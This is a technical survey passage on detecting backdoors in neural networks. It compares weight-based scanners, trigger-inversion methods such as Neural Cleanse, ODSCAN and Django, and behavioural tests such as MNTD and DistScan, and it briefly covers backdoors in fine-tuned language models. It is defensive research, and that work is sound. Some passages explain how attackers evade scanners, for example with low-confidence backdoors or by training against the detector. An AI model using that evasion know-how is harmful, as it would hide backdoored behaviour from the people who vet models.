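Few people train a large vision model from scratch. Most download a pretrained network and fine-tune it, and an attacker can do the same and then upload the result under a similar name. This suits weight-based detection well, because networks fine-tuned from one source stay close to it and to each other, while those trained separately from random weights end up in quite different regions of the solution space. Reese and colleagues say that this closeness made trojan detection significantly easier, because a scanner could examine the difference from the source model for odd behaviour. For that reason the TrojAI test team trained from scratch where it could, although its object detectors started from public pretrained models.

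Fine-tuning makes small changes, so the unit at position k usually has much the same role in every model. Subtracting the source model's weights also removes everything the models have in common. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the source and 0.51 in the suspect model, the raw value is unremarkable, but a change of 0.01 may be large for fine-tuning.

Knowing the base model is not quite enough, as a study of small language models shows. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the base model and ranked every word fragment in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights acted on it. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the base model. Khilar then compared each fragment's value with its values in a handful of clean fine-tunes,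 to find those that were unusual for the model being tested. With that correction, a piece of the true trigger came first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. The defender needed no backdoored examples, but did need the right base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it.

### Spare capacity

The main theoretical worry about reading weights is that a backdoor may be hard to detect in a model larger than its task requires. Reese and colleagues argue that many parameters in such a model hardly matter, so training can spread the backdoor thinly among them. When a hard task takes up the network's full capacity, the backdoor has to compete with the main task for parameters, and the disturbance shows in the weights.

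Suppose a trigger has to add 10 points to the target's score through features that each have the value 1. With 100 features, each weight has to rise by 0.1. With 10,000, a rise of 0.001 is enough. If the weights naturally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, each weight shifts by two standard deviations in the small layer and by a fiftieth of one in the large layer. Averaging over the row recovers some of the signal, because random variation cancels out. The shift in the average is then 20 times its standard error in the small layer but only twice in the large one. A hundredfold increase in the number of features therefore makes the signal ten times weaker relative to the noise, even for a scanner that knows exactly which weights to average.

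The TrojAI report supports the argument with a plot showing that detection accuracy falls as models grow, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues call the trend plausible but urge caution, and the plot doesn't support a much stronger claim. A larger model yields more features, and a scanner with more features needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, so the decline may come as much from having too few reference models as from backdoors being harder to find in larger models. The models also differ in architecture, and a backdoor may show more clearly in a ResNet than in a VGG, an older design.

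Other results are mixed. Huster and colleagues detected backdoors more easily in question-answering models based on two smaller language models than in those based on the larger RoBERTa. But among Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, a small six-layer convolutional network was the hardest to judge. DFBScanner found 66% of the backdoors in that design, against 100% in the much larger ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues suggest that the small network spreads the anomaly over more than one final layer, and that the effect is worse when there are few classes. With 43 classes of traffic sign, detection in the same small design rose to 98.6%. That improvement fits the capacity argument, which concerns the room left over once the network has learned its task, but the gap between the two networks on CIFAR-10 does not, at least if size measures spare room.

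If the argument is right, one possible defence is to use models with no more capacity than their task needs, so that any poisoning stands out more. Huster and colleagues propose this but had not tried it. It would mainly help organisations that commission their own models, since buyers of ready-made models have little say over their size.

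## The case for reconstructing the trigger

A weight-based scanner returns a score, and the user has to trust that it means the same for the suspect model as it did for the reference models. Trigger inversion instead searches for a small patch that makes the model mistake, say, pedestrians for cars. If the search succeeds, anyone can check the result by pasting the patch onto new photographs and counting the errors, without needing a theory of how poisoning changes a network's parameters. The search also needs no reference models, because it compares the suspect model's output with and without the patch.

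A recovered trigger also reveals the source and target classes, shows roughly what to look for in incoming images, and lets the user repair the model. Cheng and colleagues pasted recovered triggers onto clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors on these images. Attack success fell to almost zero for backdoors that change an object's class, create a false object or move a box, and the detectors stayed accurate on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning removed only the backdoor that moves a box.

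In their account of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially once the models grew larger. They also call it computationally intensive, and much of the work on detectors has gone into reducing the search so that it can finish.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) set out the basic method for classifiers. Making a clean model classify every picture as a stop sign usually requires changing much of each picture. If the model has a backdoor that leads to "stop sign", a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The scanner therefore looks for the smallest change that leads to each class and checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

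A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the image at that pixel:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here i and j give the pixel's position and c its colour channel. This is the attacker's blending formula, with a separate visibility for each pixel. A real patch has a mask of only zeros and ones, but allowing fractional values lets the search follow a gradient.

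For a candidate target class $y_t$, the scanner takes a set of clean images and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the model f, which falls as the model becomes more confident that the altered images belong to $y_t$. The second term penalises the size of the mask. Without it, the search could cover each image with a complete picture of the target class. The scanner adjusts the weight λ, which balances the two terms, during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

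The scanner runs this search once for each class and compares the mask sizes. Suppose a model has seven classes, with masks of 12, 52, 55, 60, 63, 70 and 78 pixels. The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 8. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 11.9. The smallest mask is 48 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 48 / 11.9, or about 4. The scanner treats any class with an index above 2 and an unusually small mask as a backdoor target.

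Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method was less reliable at identifying the target class. In a face classifier covering 1,283 people, it flagged the target class but also 23 others.

The recovered patch was often close to the original. On traffic signs, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. On two face models that another team had backdoored, the recovered patch was in a different part of the image and about 6 and 11 times smaller than the real trigger, but it still activated the same internal neurons. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence of a shortcut to the target class, but a filter that looks for that exact patch in incoming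 images could miss the real one.

Scanning the model with 1,283 people as classes took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours. For one-to-one backdoors, the scanner would have to run a search for each pair of classes rather than for each class.

### ABS and Pixel

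A trigger search that starts from random values can find a natural feature of the target class instead of the trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on a classifier in which a yellow rectangle led to the label "airplane". It found something like the rectangle in about 60% of runs and what looked like a wing in the other 40%. A wing is a real feature of aeroplanes, and the patch for it need not be smaller than the patches for other classes, so the outlier test can miss the backdoor.

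Before searching for a trigger, ABS changes the activation of one neuron at a time and records the effect on the output. If a neuron raises the score of one class whatever the image shows, ABS searches for a patch that excites that neuron, and it flags the model only if such a patch consistently changes the predicted label. ABS also needs few images. On CIFAR-10, with triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse found about 67% of the backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images and 20% when it had one image per class. With one image per class, ABS found over 90% in most of the settings that Liu, Lee and colleagues tried. It relies on a single neuron being able to raise the target class's score, and they acknowledge that a more advanced attack could spread the backdoor over a group of neurons.

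Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, changed the search itself. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and optimises both at once, which creates many dead ends. It tends to finish with faint changes to a large number of pixels, and it cannot remove them without losing the effect. The newer method, which later papers call Pixel, has no mask. It gives each pixel one number for brightening, $b_p$, and one for darkening, $b_n$:

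$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh b_p + 1\big)\,x_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh b_n + 1\big)\,x_{\max}\Big)$$

Here $x_{\max}$ is the largest pixel value, 255, and "clip" keeps the result within the valid range. The tanh function is flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at no change or at full change, and a penalty on the total change pushes most pixels towards no change. One test tried to make a classifier label loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse altered 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of new images, while Pixel altered 822 and succeeded on 70%.

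### Patches that fool clean models

The classifier in the turtle test had no planted backdoor. Tao and colleagues had downloaded a normally trained model, and a good enough search found a small patch that fooled it most of the time. They call this a natural backdoor. It can arise from a bias in the training data. For example, if one person in a collection of face photographs always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses alone may be enough to make the model identify the wearer as that person.

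These patches are a serious source of false alarms for trigger inversion. An optimiser returns its best patch for every pair of classes, poisoned or not, so a scanner has to decide whether the patch works too well for the model to be clean. With object detectors, the success rates of natural patches and recovered triggers overlap. Cheng and colleagues report that many natural patches succeed on more than half of the images, while the triggers they recovered from backdoored detectors often succeeded on only 50–70%. In one clean model from TrojAI's round 13, the search found a patch that hid part of a road sign and made the model report a similar sign instead. The patch succeeded 60% of the time and resembled the patterns that the test team used as triggers.

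A patch that works is therefore direct evidence of misbehaviour, but not of poisoning. Wang, Yao and colleagues defend their 23 false positives as a useful warning about classes that are easy to attack, since the user has reason to worry whether or not the model was poisoned. This defence is weaker for detectors. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attack on a self-driving car may have to fool the detector continuously for some time. A patch that fails on four images in ten is poorly suited to that, and a scanner that rejects every model with such a patch may leave the user few models to choose from.

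### Why the search breaks down on detectors

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by following the gradient from the model's output back to the pixels. On a detector, the search has to start from the candidate boxes, before the confidence filter and non-maximum suppression (NMS), and it needs a way to select which boxes to change.

A classifier gives one label per image, and a patch usually works wherever the attacker placed it during training. In a detector, a scanner has to search over both the trigger's position and the box it affects. Cheng and colleagues count the combinations as N × B × B, for N target classes, B possible positions for the trigger and B possible final positions for the attacked box. With 80 classes and two billion possible boxes, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁰ combinations, not counting the choice of trigger colours.

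The shortcut of fixing the trigger near an object and trying to change every candidate box around it fails because the real trigger affects only a few of those boxes. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which presents a scanner from the same Purdue University group as ODSCAN, reports that in one backdoored detector the true trigger affected about ten of the 84 candidate boxes around the attacked object. In the other boxes, it raised the target class's probability by an average of at most one in ten billion. The attack needs to flip only one box, but the average loss over all 84 mostly reflects boxes that even the real trigger barely affects. In another model, the loss stayed above 10 throughout the search and the patch never became effective.

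Disappearance backdoors mislead the search in the opposite direction. A detector already labels most candidate boxes around an object as "background" with high confidence, because only a few of them fit the object well. In a model that Shen and colleagues examined, this was true of 85% of the nearby boxes before anyone added a trigger. The average loss can therefore be very low while the detector still finds the object. In one search they show, the loss fell to 0.1 or less, but the object did not disappear in any image.

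Finally, the patch may have to be nearly exact. The results of Neural Cleanse show that a rough copy of the trigger often works in a classifier. In one of TrojAI's detectors, the trigger was a grey triangle that the model reported as an object. Even when Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's true position and size and the right target class, so it only had to find the shape and colours, the patch it returned hardly ever worked.

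### How ODSCAN shrinks the search

ODSCAN discards most of these combinations before it begins full optimisation. The table shows how the number falls for an SSD model with 80 classes.

| What the scanner has to try | Size of the search | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every target class, trigger position and final box | N × B × B | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| The same, but only the model's own M candidate boxes as final boxes | N × M × B | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
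| Every target class, with the trigger near an object and all candidates optimised together | N | 80 |
| A shortlist of class pairs | constant | 5 |

The step from B to M relies on the candidate boxes covering an image densely. Cheng and colleagues picked 100 random regions in a picture and found that for most of them, one of the SSD model's 8,732 candidates overlapped the region by more than half. If a trigger moves a box to a new place, a candidate is probably already there.

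A scanner that searches only around objects misses few triggers, because most triggers work only near the object they affect. In one TrojAI model, a patch close to a sign changed its class, but the same patch further away did nothing. Triggers that worked at a distance also worked close up. Cheng and colleagues argue that a trigger with a reliable effect across the whole image would need such heavy poisoning that a simple comparison of the model's responses could reveal it.

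The scanner can also identify the likely final boxes during the search, because they are the candidates whose confidence rises more than others' when a patch pushes the model towards the target class. That leaves one search per target class, if we treat the number of possible source objects in a picture as a small constant. The shortlist then fixes the number of searches at five, however many classes the model has. Making the shortlist still means going through every class, but only with forward passes through the network, which take far less computation than optimising a patch.

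### ODSCAN step by step

To shortlist source–target class pairs, ODSCAN stamps random patches on or near the objects in clean images of each class. It averages the class probabilities of every candidate box that overlaps an object by at least half, and the five pairs with the highest averages go on to the next stage. Poisoning has brought the source class close to the target class, so even a random patch that poorly imitates the trigger tends to raise the target's probability. In a detector whose backdoor turned horses into bears, only "horse" had a higher probability than "bear". ODSCAN also treats background as a class, so the same procedure covers false objects and disappearances.

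A shortlist of five pairs seems to be enough. Cheng and colleagues tested the shortlist on 36 backdoored models, 12 for each of three attack types. It contained the right pair for 35 models when it had five pairs, and for 28 when it had two. Extending it to ten pairs still missed the right pair for the remaining model.

**Warm-up.** For each pair on the list, the scanner places a patch near a source object and optimises it against a loss that sums over all n candidate boxes:

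$$\text{Loss}_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} B(b_i, \hat b)\; L(l_i, y_t)$$

Here $\hat b$ is the object's true box, $b_i$ is a candidate box, $l_i$ holds the candidate's class probabilities, and L is the cross-entropy for the target class $y_t$. The factor B is 1 if the candidate overlaps the object by at least half and −1 otherwise, so the patch must also avoid changing distant boxes. When the source class is background, the two values are swapped. Twenty rounds of this optimization rarely produce a working trigger, because too many boxes that will never flip contribute to the gradient. The rounds do make the vulnerable boxes stand out slightly.

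**Dynamic box selection.** The scanner then multiplies each box's term by the confidence that the box already has in the target class:

$$\text{Loss}_d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} B(b_i, \hat b)\; l_i[y_t]\; L(l_i, y_t)$$

If two boxes near the object have target confidences of 0.2 and 0.001, they contribute 1.6 and 6.9 to the loss during warm-up, so the box that is unlikely to flip dominates. With the new factor, they contribute 0.32 and 0.007, and the search concentrates on the box that is close to flipping. The factor has to act as a fixed weight within each step, because otherwise the search could reduce the loss by lowering the confidence of boxes that are close to flipping. In an example with a false-object backdoor, the loss fell slowly for 20 rounds of warm-up and then dropped sharply within ten rounds of box selection. Cheng and colleagues supplied the trigger's true position and shape for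 that demonstration.

**The polygon mask.** Throughout both stages, ODSCAN restricts the shape of the patch. It starts from a square, usually 5–10% as wide as the image, and lets four straight lines cut off its corners. Eight numbers fix where the lines cross the edges, and by changing them the search can produce triangles, rectangles, trapezoids and other simple shapes. A line that crosses the edges at $(x_1, 0)$ and $(0, y_1)$ keeps the pixels for which

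$$v = y_1 x + x_1 y - x_1 y_1$$

is positive. A strict yes-or-no rule would have no useful gradient, so the scanner replaces it with a steep but smooth curve:

$$H(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(\gamma v) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With γ = 10, a pixel at v = 0.2 gets a mask value of 0.98, one at 0.1 gets 0.88 and one at −0.1 gets 0.12. The product of the four curves is the polygon, which the scanner multiplies by an ordinary mask like the one in Neural Cleanse. The search can then improve the outline and colours together, and it no longer produces scattered pixels. The restriction also assumes that the attacker used a compact patch, which is not true of patterns spread over the whole picture.

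ODSCAN flags a model if any recovered patch succeeds on at least 60% of the images and produces boxes with an average confidence of at least 0.8 in the target class. The confidence test is meant to screen out natural patches. In one comparison, average confidence was over 0.95 for five triggers recovered from backdoored models and about 0.8 for five natural patches from clean models.

Cheng and colleagues chose these thresholds by running ODSCAN on TrojAI's labelled training models, which weakens the claim that trigger inversion needs no reference models. Recovered patches succeeded on average on 42% of images in clean models and 85% in backdoored ones. The team then used the same two thresholds for every architecture, dataset and type of attack, so ODSCAN relies far less on known models than a trained classifier does.

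An attacker could also evade the confidence test by training a backdoor to report the target class with low confidence. Cheng and colleagues trained detectors this way, with intended confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.51. ODSCAN recovered triggers that worked on every image, with confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. Cheng and colleagues count this as a success because a clean model gave 0.002. However, all three values are below the scanner's normal threshold of 0.8, so these models would pass as clean.

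### Accuracy, time and the contribution of each part

Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with four older inversion scanners on the training models from TrojAI's two detector rounds. About half of these models were clean. The older scanners were Neural Cleanse, ABS, Pixel and Tabor, which extends Neural Cleanse with penalties for scattered patterns. Cheng and colleagues adapted all four to work on candidate boxes.

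| Scanner | Backdoors found | False alarms | Accuracy | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 34.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% | 50.6 |
| Tabor | 31.8% | 9.6% | 61.9% | 52.8 |
| Pixel | 17.8% | 7.4% | 56.2% | 49.7 |
| ABS | 34.2% | 14.2% | 60.7% | 0.14 |
| ODSCAN | 95.3% | 5.9% | 94.7% | 0.12 |

The older scanners did little better than calling every model clean. Pixel finds much smaller patches than Neural Cleanse in classifiers, but it found the fewest backdoors here. Its smoother search did not help while it was optimising for the wrong boxes. ABS was as fast as ODSCAN because it also narrows the search before optimising, but it missed about two-thirds of the backdoors. It has no result for DETR because it works only on convolutional networks.

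The table overstates every scanner's accuracy. ODSCAN's thresholds came from the same models it was tested on, and each older scanner was given the threshold that produced its best accuracy. The older scanners had this advantage too, so it cannot explain a gap of more than 30 points, and ODSCAN also performed well on TrojAI's hidden test models. It ran in about seven minutes, within the contest's ten-minute limit, which the three slow scanners exceeded by a factor of roughly 300.

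Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of ODSCAN matter by removing them one at a time and scanning 12 clean and 12 backdoored detectors of synthetic street scenes.

| Version | Backdoors found (of 12) | False alarms (of 12) | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11 | 1 | 91.7% | 449 |
| Without the shortlist | 11 | 2 | 87.5% | 8,565 |
| Without the polygon mask | 6 | 1 | 70.8% | 463 |
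| Without dynamic box selection | 9 | 1 | 83.3% | 510 |
| Without the confidence test | 12 | 4 | 83.3% | 444 |

With 24 models, each one accounts for about four percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Without the polygon mask, the scanner misses five more backdoors. That difference is less likely to be chance, and it supports the view that these triggers have to be nearly exact. The shortlist hardly affects accuracy but makes the scanner 19 times faster. The confidence test makes the scanner miss one more backdoor but prevents three false alarms, as expected if natural patches cause most false alarms.

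The size of the search area mattered as much as the polygon. With a square 6% as wide as the image, ODSCAN classified 91.7% of the models correctly. Its accuracy was 83.3% at a width of 3%, 66.7% at 12%, and 62.5% at 25%, where it found only 3 of the 12 backdoors. Cheng and colleagues explain that injected triggers are usually 5–10% as wide as the image, and that a much larger area makes a precise trigger hard to find. Part of ODSCAN's success therefore comes from a good guess about the trigger's size. A defender who cannot make that guess would have to repeat the scan at several widths, which would take longer.

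### Django: a bell curve over the boxes

Django appeared a year before ODSCAN and solves the problem of too many boxes differently. Shen and colleagues designed it for a narrower scope, mainly misclassification and disappearance backdoors with polygon triggers. The defender supplies ten clean images per class.

Their starting point was focal loss, a common way of training detectors that gives extra weight to boxes the model still gets wrong. A scanner needs roughly the reverse, because the boxes that resist the patch are the ones the backdoor does not touch. But it should not concentrate on boxes that have already flipped either, because there is nothing left to gain from them. Django therefore gives the most weight to boxes in between:

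$$L_k = -\,J(\hat b_k, b^*)\;\varphi\big(\hat p_k^{\,\gamma};\,\mu,\sigma\big)\,\ln \hat p_k$$

J is the overlap between candidate box k and the object's true box $b^*$, and $\hat p_k$ is the candidate's confidence score for the target class. The function φ is a normal bell curve with centre μ and width σ, and the exponent γ adjusts how confidence maps onto it.

The search starts with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the curve is almost flat over that range, so even a box with a confidence of 1 gets 90% of the maximum weight. The scanner optimises μ and σ together with the patch, and the centre moves up as the curve narrows. At μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, with γ = 1, a box at 0.5 would have full weight and boxes at 0.1 or 0.9 would have about 14% of it. In a disappearance backdoor, the narrower curve reduces the influence of boxes that already had high confidence in "background".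 ODSCAN's weight, by contrast, keeps rising with the box's confidence in the target.

Django also makes a shortlist, but without stamping patches. It runs the model on clean images of each class and notes the five most likely classes for every predicted box. If another class appears in at least half of the cases, the two classes go on the list as a pair. The idea is that a backdoored model favours the target class even when the trigger is absent. On COCO models this cut the number of pairs from 6,320 to an average of 93, and on synthetic street scenes from 2,602 to 47. The true pair stayed on the list in more than 88% of the backdoored models. ODSCAN's random patches allow a much shorter list, which probably helps to explain why Django is slower. Django's average time ranged from 229 seconds for DETR to 2,129 seconds for Faster R-CNN on the street scenes.

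Shen and colleagues evaluated Django on 168 TrojAI detectors, in six combinations of dataset and architecture, and its ROC-AUC was between 0.875 and 1.0 in each combination. Their comparison with older scanners is more informative than ODSCAN's in one respect, because they also gave Django's shortlist of class pairs to Neural Cleanse, Pixel and Tabor. These scanners then finished in 5 to 48 minutes instead of reaching the one-hour limit, but none scored above 0.76 on any combination. The shortlist makes inversion fast enough to finish within the limit, but the search still fails if it treats all nearby boxes alike.

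Django's own ablation supports the same conclusion. Without the bell curve, its ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.75 on SSD, and from 0.875 to 0.75 on both Faster R-CNN and DETR. There were only eight models of each architecture, so the exact figures mean little. The curve's exact shape seems to matter less than whether it peaks in the middle. On 20 other models, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the normal distribution. Cheng and colleagues did not compare ODSCAN with Django, so their results do not show which way of weighting the boxes works better.

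## Behavioural tests that do not reconstruct a trigger

Trigger inversion detects a backdoor only if the search finds a patch that works. Some researchers therefore skip the search and look for side effects of the backdoor training, which can also change how a model responds to inputs without the trigger. Those changes may be enough to detect the backdoor.

A behavioural test that does not reconstruct the trigger can work without a guess about the trigger's size or shape, but it produces no patch that anyone could paste onto a photograph to check the verdict. It also needs a standard of normal behaviour, and the methods differ mainly in where they get that standard.

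### Learned test images: MNTD and ULP

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced MNTD, a method for classifiers that uses reference models to set its standard for detecting backdoors. It runs the suspect model on ten special images and passes the outputs to a second, much smaller classifier, which predicts whether the model has a backdoor. If the suspect model has ten classes, it outputs ten class scores per image, so the second classifier receives 100 numbers.

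The defender first trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models. For each backdoored one, a program picks the trigger's shape, place, colours and transparency at random, along with the target class and the poisoning rate. The aim of this variety is to make the scanner respond to backdoors in general. The defender then solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\Big(g_\theta\big(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_k)\big),\; b_i\Big)$$

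Here $f_i$ is a reference model, $b_i$ is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if not, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the test images, $g_\theta$ is the second classifier with parameters θ, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The images begin as random noise. Clean and backdoored models produce similar outputs for most inputs, so the optimisation adjusts the pixels and the second classifier together until the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible.

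Computing those gradients requires the weights of the reference models, but the suspect model only has to return its class scores, so MNTD can test a model behind a remote service. MNTD needs reference models, as most weight-based scanners do, but it is a behavioural method because it uses only the suspect model's outputs as evidence. Cheng and colleagues classify it as weight analysis.

On classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), MNTD's ROC-AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00, even though the CIFAR-10 reference models, trained on 2% of the data, classified only 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test. All the reference backdoors had a single target class, yet MNTD also scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 models with all-to-all backdoors, where Neural Cleanse scored 0.52. A version trained only on clean reference models did worse, scoring 0.64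 and 0.74 on the two kinds of CIFAR-10 backdoor and no better than guessing on one kind of MNIST backdoor.

Preparing MNTD's scanner for MNIST took about 14 hours on one graphics card, after which checking each model took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation and took 57 seconds per model, so MNTD saves time only after about 860 models for the same task. Xu and colleagues also got good results with 256 reference models, which would lower that number to about 55. MNTD therefore suits a marketplace that checks many similar models better than a buyer who has just one.

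In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) developed nearly the same method, known as ULP. They also penalised rough, noisy patterns and randomly switched off parts of the reference models during training so that the patterns would depend less on one architecture. Their backdoors were one-to-one, and the test models had triggers that did not occur in the reference models. With ten patterns, ULP had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 on two architectures for traffic signs, and 0.92 on TinyImageNet. With random noise instead of the learned patterns, the ROC-AUC was 0.86 on MNIST but below 0.60 on the other datasets.

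Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored model reacts to some part of it. If so, the method should work less well on triggers that look nothing like those in the reference models.

The published scores for ULP may also be too high. In *TRIGS*, Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) ran the released code on the released models, using ten separately trained sets of patterns. They got an average ROC-AUC of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on TinyImageNet, and could not get close to the original figures. MNTD also did much worse in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge than in its original tests.

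Hussein and colleagues' scanner, TRIGS, creates new images for each suspect model instead of reusing one set for all models. For every class, it generates one image that minimises the class score and one that maximises it. A classifier trained on such images from reference models then labels the suspect model as clean or backdoored. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 model whose trigger sat in a corner, the score-minimising images had clear marks in their corners. The best version of TRIGS scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on TinyImageNet, on the same models that had been difficult for ULP. TRIGS is close to trigger inversion because it optimises images against the suspect model, but those images do not have to work as triggers.

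An attacker who obtains the test images and the second classifier can defeat both MNTD and ULP by adding the scanner's score to the training objective. To counter this, Xu and colleagues have the defender give the second classifier random parameters, keep them secret and tune only the test images, so the attacker can train only against a different random classifier. Against attackers who did this, the average ROC-AUC over nine combinations of task and trigger was 0.89, with a low of 0.76 on one kind of CIFAR-10 backdoor.

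### SRI's table of relabelled objects

A detector returns a different number of boxes for each image, so its outputs do not form a fixed-length input for a second classifier. SRI's scanner for the second TrojAI detector round summarises them in a table instead. Each row is an object's true class, each column is the class the detector reports, and each cell records how often that change happens when the image contains a trial trigger. A network trained on reference models then judges the table as a whole. ODSCAN's shortlist uses similar information to choose which pairs of classes to search.

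Class numbers are arbitrary, so a backdoor that turns class 3 into class 7 should look as suspicious as one that turns class 5 into class 2. An ordinary network would have to learn each case separately. With 80 classes the table has 6,400 cells, and the round supplied fewer than 130 training models. SRI therefore used a permutation-symmetric network, whose output stays the same when the table's rows and columns are reordered in the same way.

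Reese and colleagues explain the principle with a function of N inputs whose order does not matter. Up to the squared terms, any such function has the form

$$f(x)=p+q\,S+r\,S^2+t\,Q,\qquad S=\sum_i x_i,\quad Q=\sum_i x_i^2$$

This expansion has four free parameters, regardless of the number of inputs. Without the symmetry, it would have N² + N + 1 coefficients for N inputs, or 6,481 for 80 inputs. SRI's network alternates sums of this kind with ordinary layers.

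Suppose a detector has three classes. In a clean model, the trial triggers make the detector classify 10% of the objects in each class as each of the other two. In a backdoored model, they make it classify 60% of pedestrians as cars and change nothing else. The six cells that record a change of class add up to 0.6 in both models, but the sum of their squares is 0.06 for the clean model and 0.36 for the backdoored one. Renumbering the classes does not change these sums, so the network can learn that concentrated errors are suspicious without learning which classes are involved.

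The same network design also accepts raw weight matrices, which is probably why Reese and colleagues describe it in their chapter on weight analysis. The table can reveal a backdoor only if some trial trigger is close enough to the real one to activate the backdoor at least sometimes.

### DistScan: class frequencies before NMS

DistScan, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, relies on a detector learning how common each class is. If half the labelled objects in the training data are people, "person" should also be common among the thousands of candidate boxes that the detector produces before NMS. Poisoning disturbs these learned frequencies, and Wang and colleagues found that the disturbance remains when the input images are clean. DistScan uses no trial triggers and no classifier trained on reference models.

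The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the detector on a set of clean images and collect the class predictions before NMS.
2. Drop every prediction with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Count the remaining predictions in each class over all the images, and divide by the total to get the observed shares, B.
4. Divide the number of labelled training objects in each class by the total to get the training shares, R.
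5. Measure the distance between B and R, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two:

$$JS(B,R)=\tfrac12\sum_c B_c\ln\frac{B_c}{A_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c R_c\ln\frac{R_c}{A_c},\qquad A_c=\frac{B_c+R_c}{2}$$

For example, suppose three classes have training shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the detector's predictions have shares of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The averages are 0.425, 0.275 and 0.30. The first sum is 0.0233 and the second is 0.0263, so the divergence is about 0.025 in natural units. Identical shares would give 0, and the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69. The formula still works when a class receives no predictions, because the average is above zero as long as the class occurs in the training data. Whether 0.025 is suspicious depends on how much clean models' predictions usually differ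 from their training shares.

The shift also varies with the kind of attack. Backdoors with a target class raised that class's share, and disappearance backdoors lowered the share of the classes they attacked. SPONGE and BLINDING, the two most destructive scene-level attacks, shifted many classes at once. This makes the method appealing for scene-level backdoors, where trigger inversion has no particular pair of classes to search for. In tests on such backdoors, DistScan classified 97% of models correctly, far more than ODSCAN or MIA.

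That accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the test was 67.6% accurate with random full images, where guessing would give 50%. Using ten single-object crops per class, all resized to the same dimensions, raised accuracy to 96.3%. For the one-stage detector YOLOv5, full images worked better, giving 100% accuracy against 88.9% for crops. Wang and colleagues explain that the classification head of Faster R-CNN learns from regions around objects, whereas YOLOv5 learns from whole images, and that the test works best on the kind of input each was trained on.

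The success of the crops is a little surprising, because they contain every class equally often, while people are by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC. A detector that found only the objects in the crops would detect each class equally often and look abnormal. The match with the training data must therefore come largely from low-confidence detections of classes that are not in the picture, so the cut-off in the second step is important.

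| Confidence cut-off | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 0.001 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 97.2% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.05 | 90.7% | 95.4% | 71.3% | 78.7% |

Without a cut-off, the test fails completely on Faster R-CNN, because that detector gives every region one prediction per class, which makes all the counts equal. A high cut-off discards useful predictions along with the noise. The test works on YOLOv5 with a wide range of cut-offs, but on Faster R-CNN with COCO, doubling the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowers performance by 28 percentage points. The table comes from the same models as the main results, so it is unclear whether 0.0005 would suit a detector with a different architecture or set of classes.

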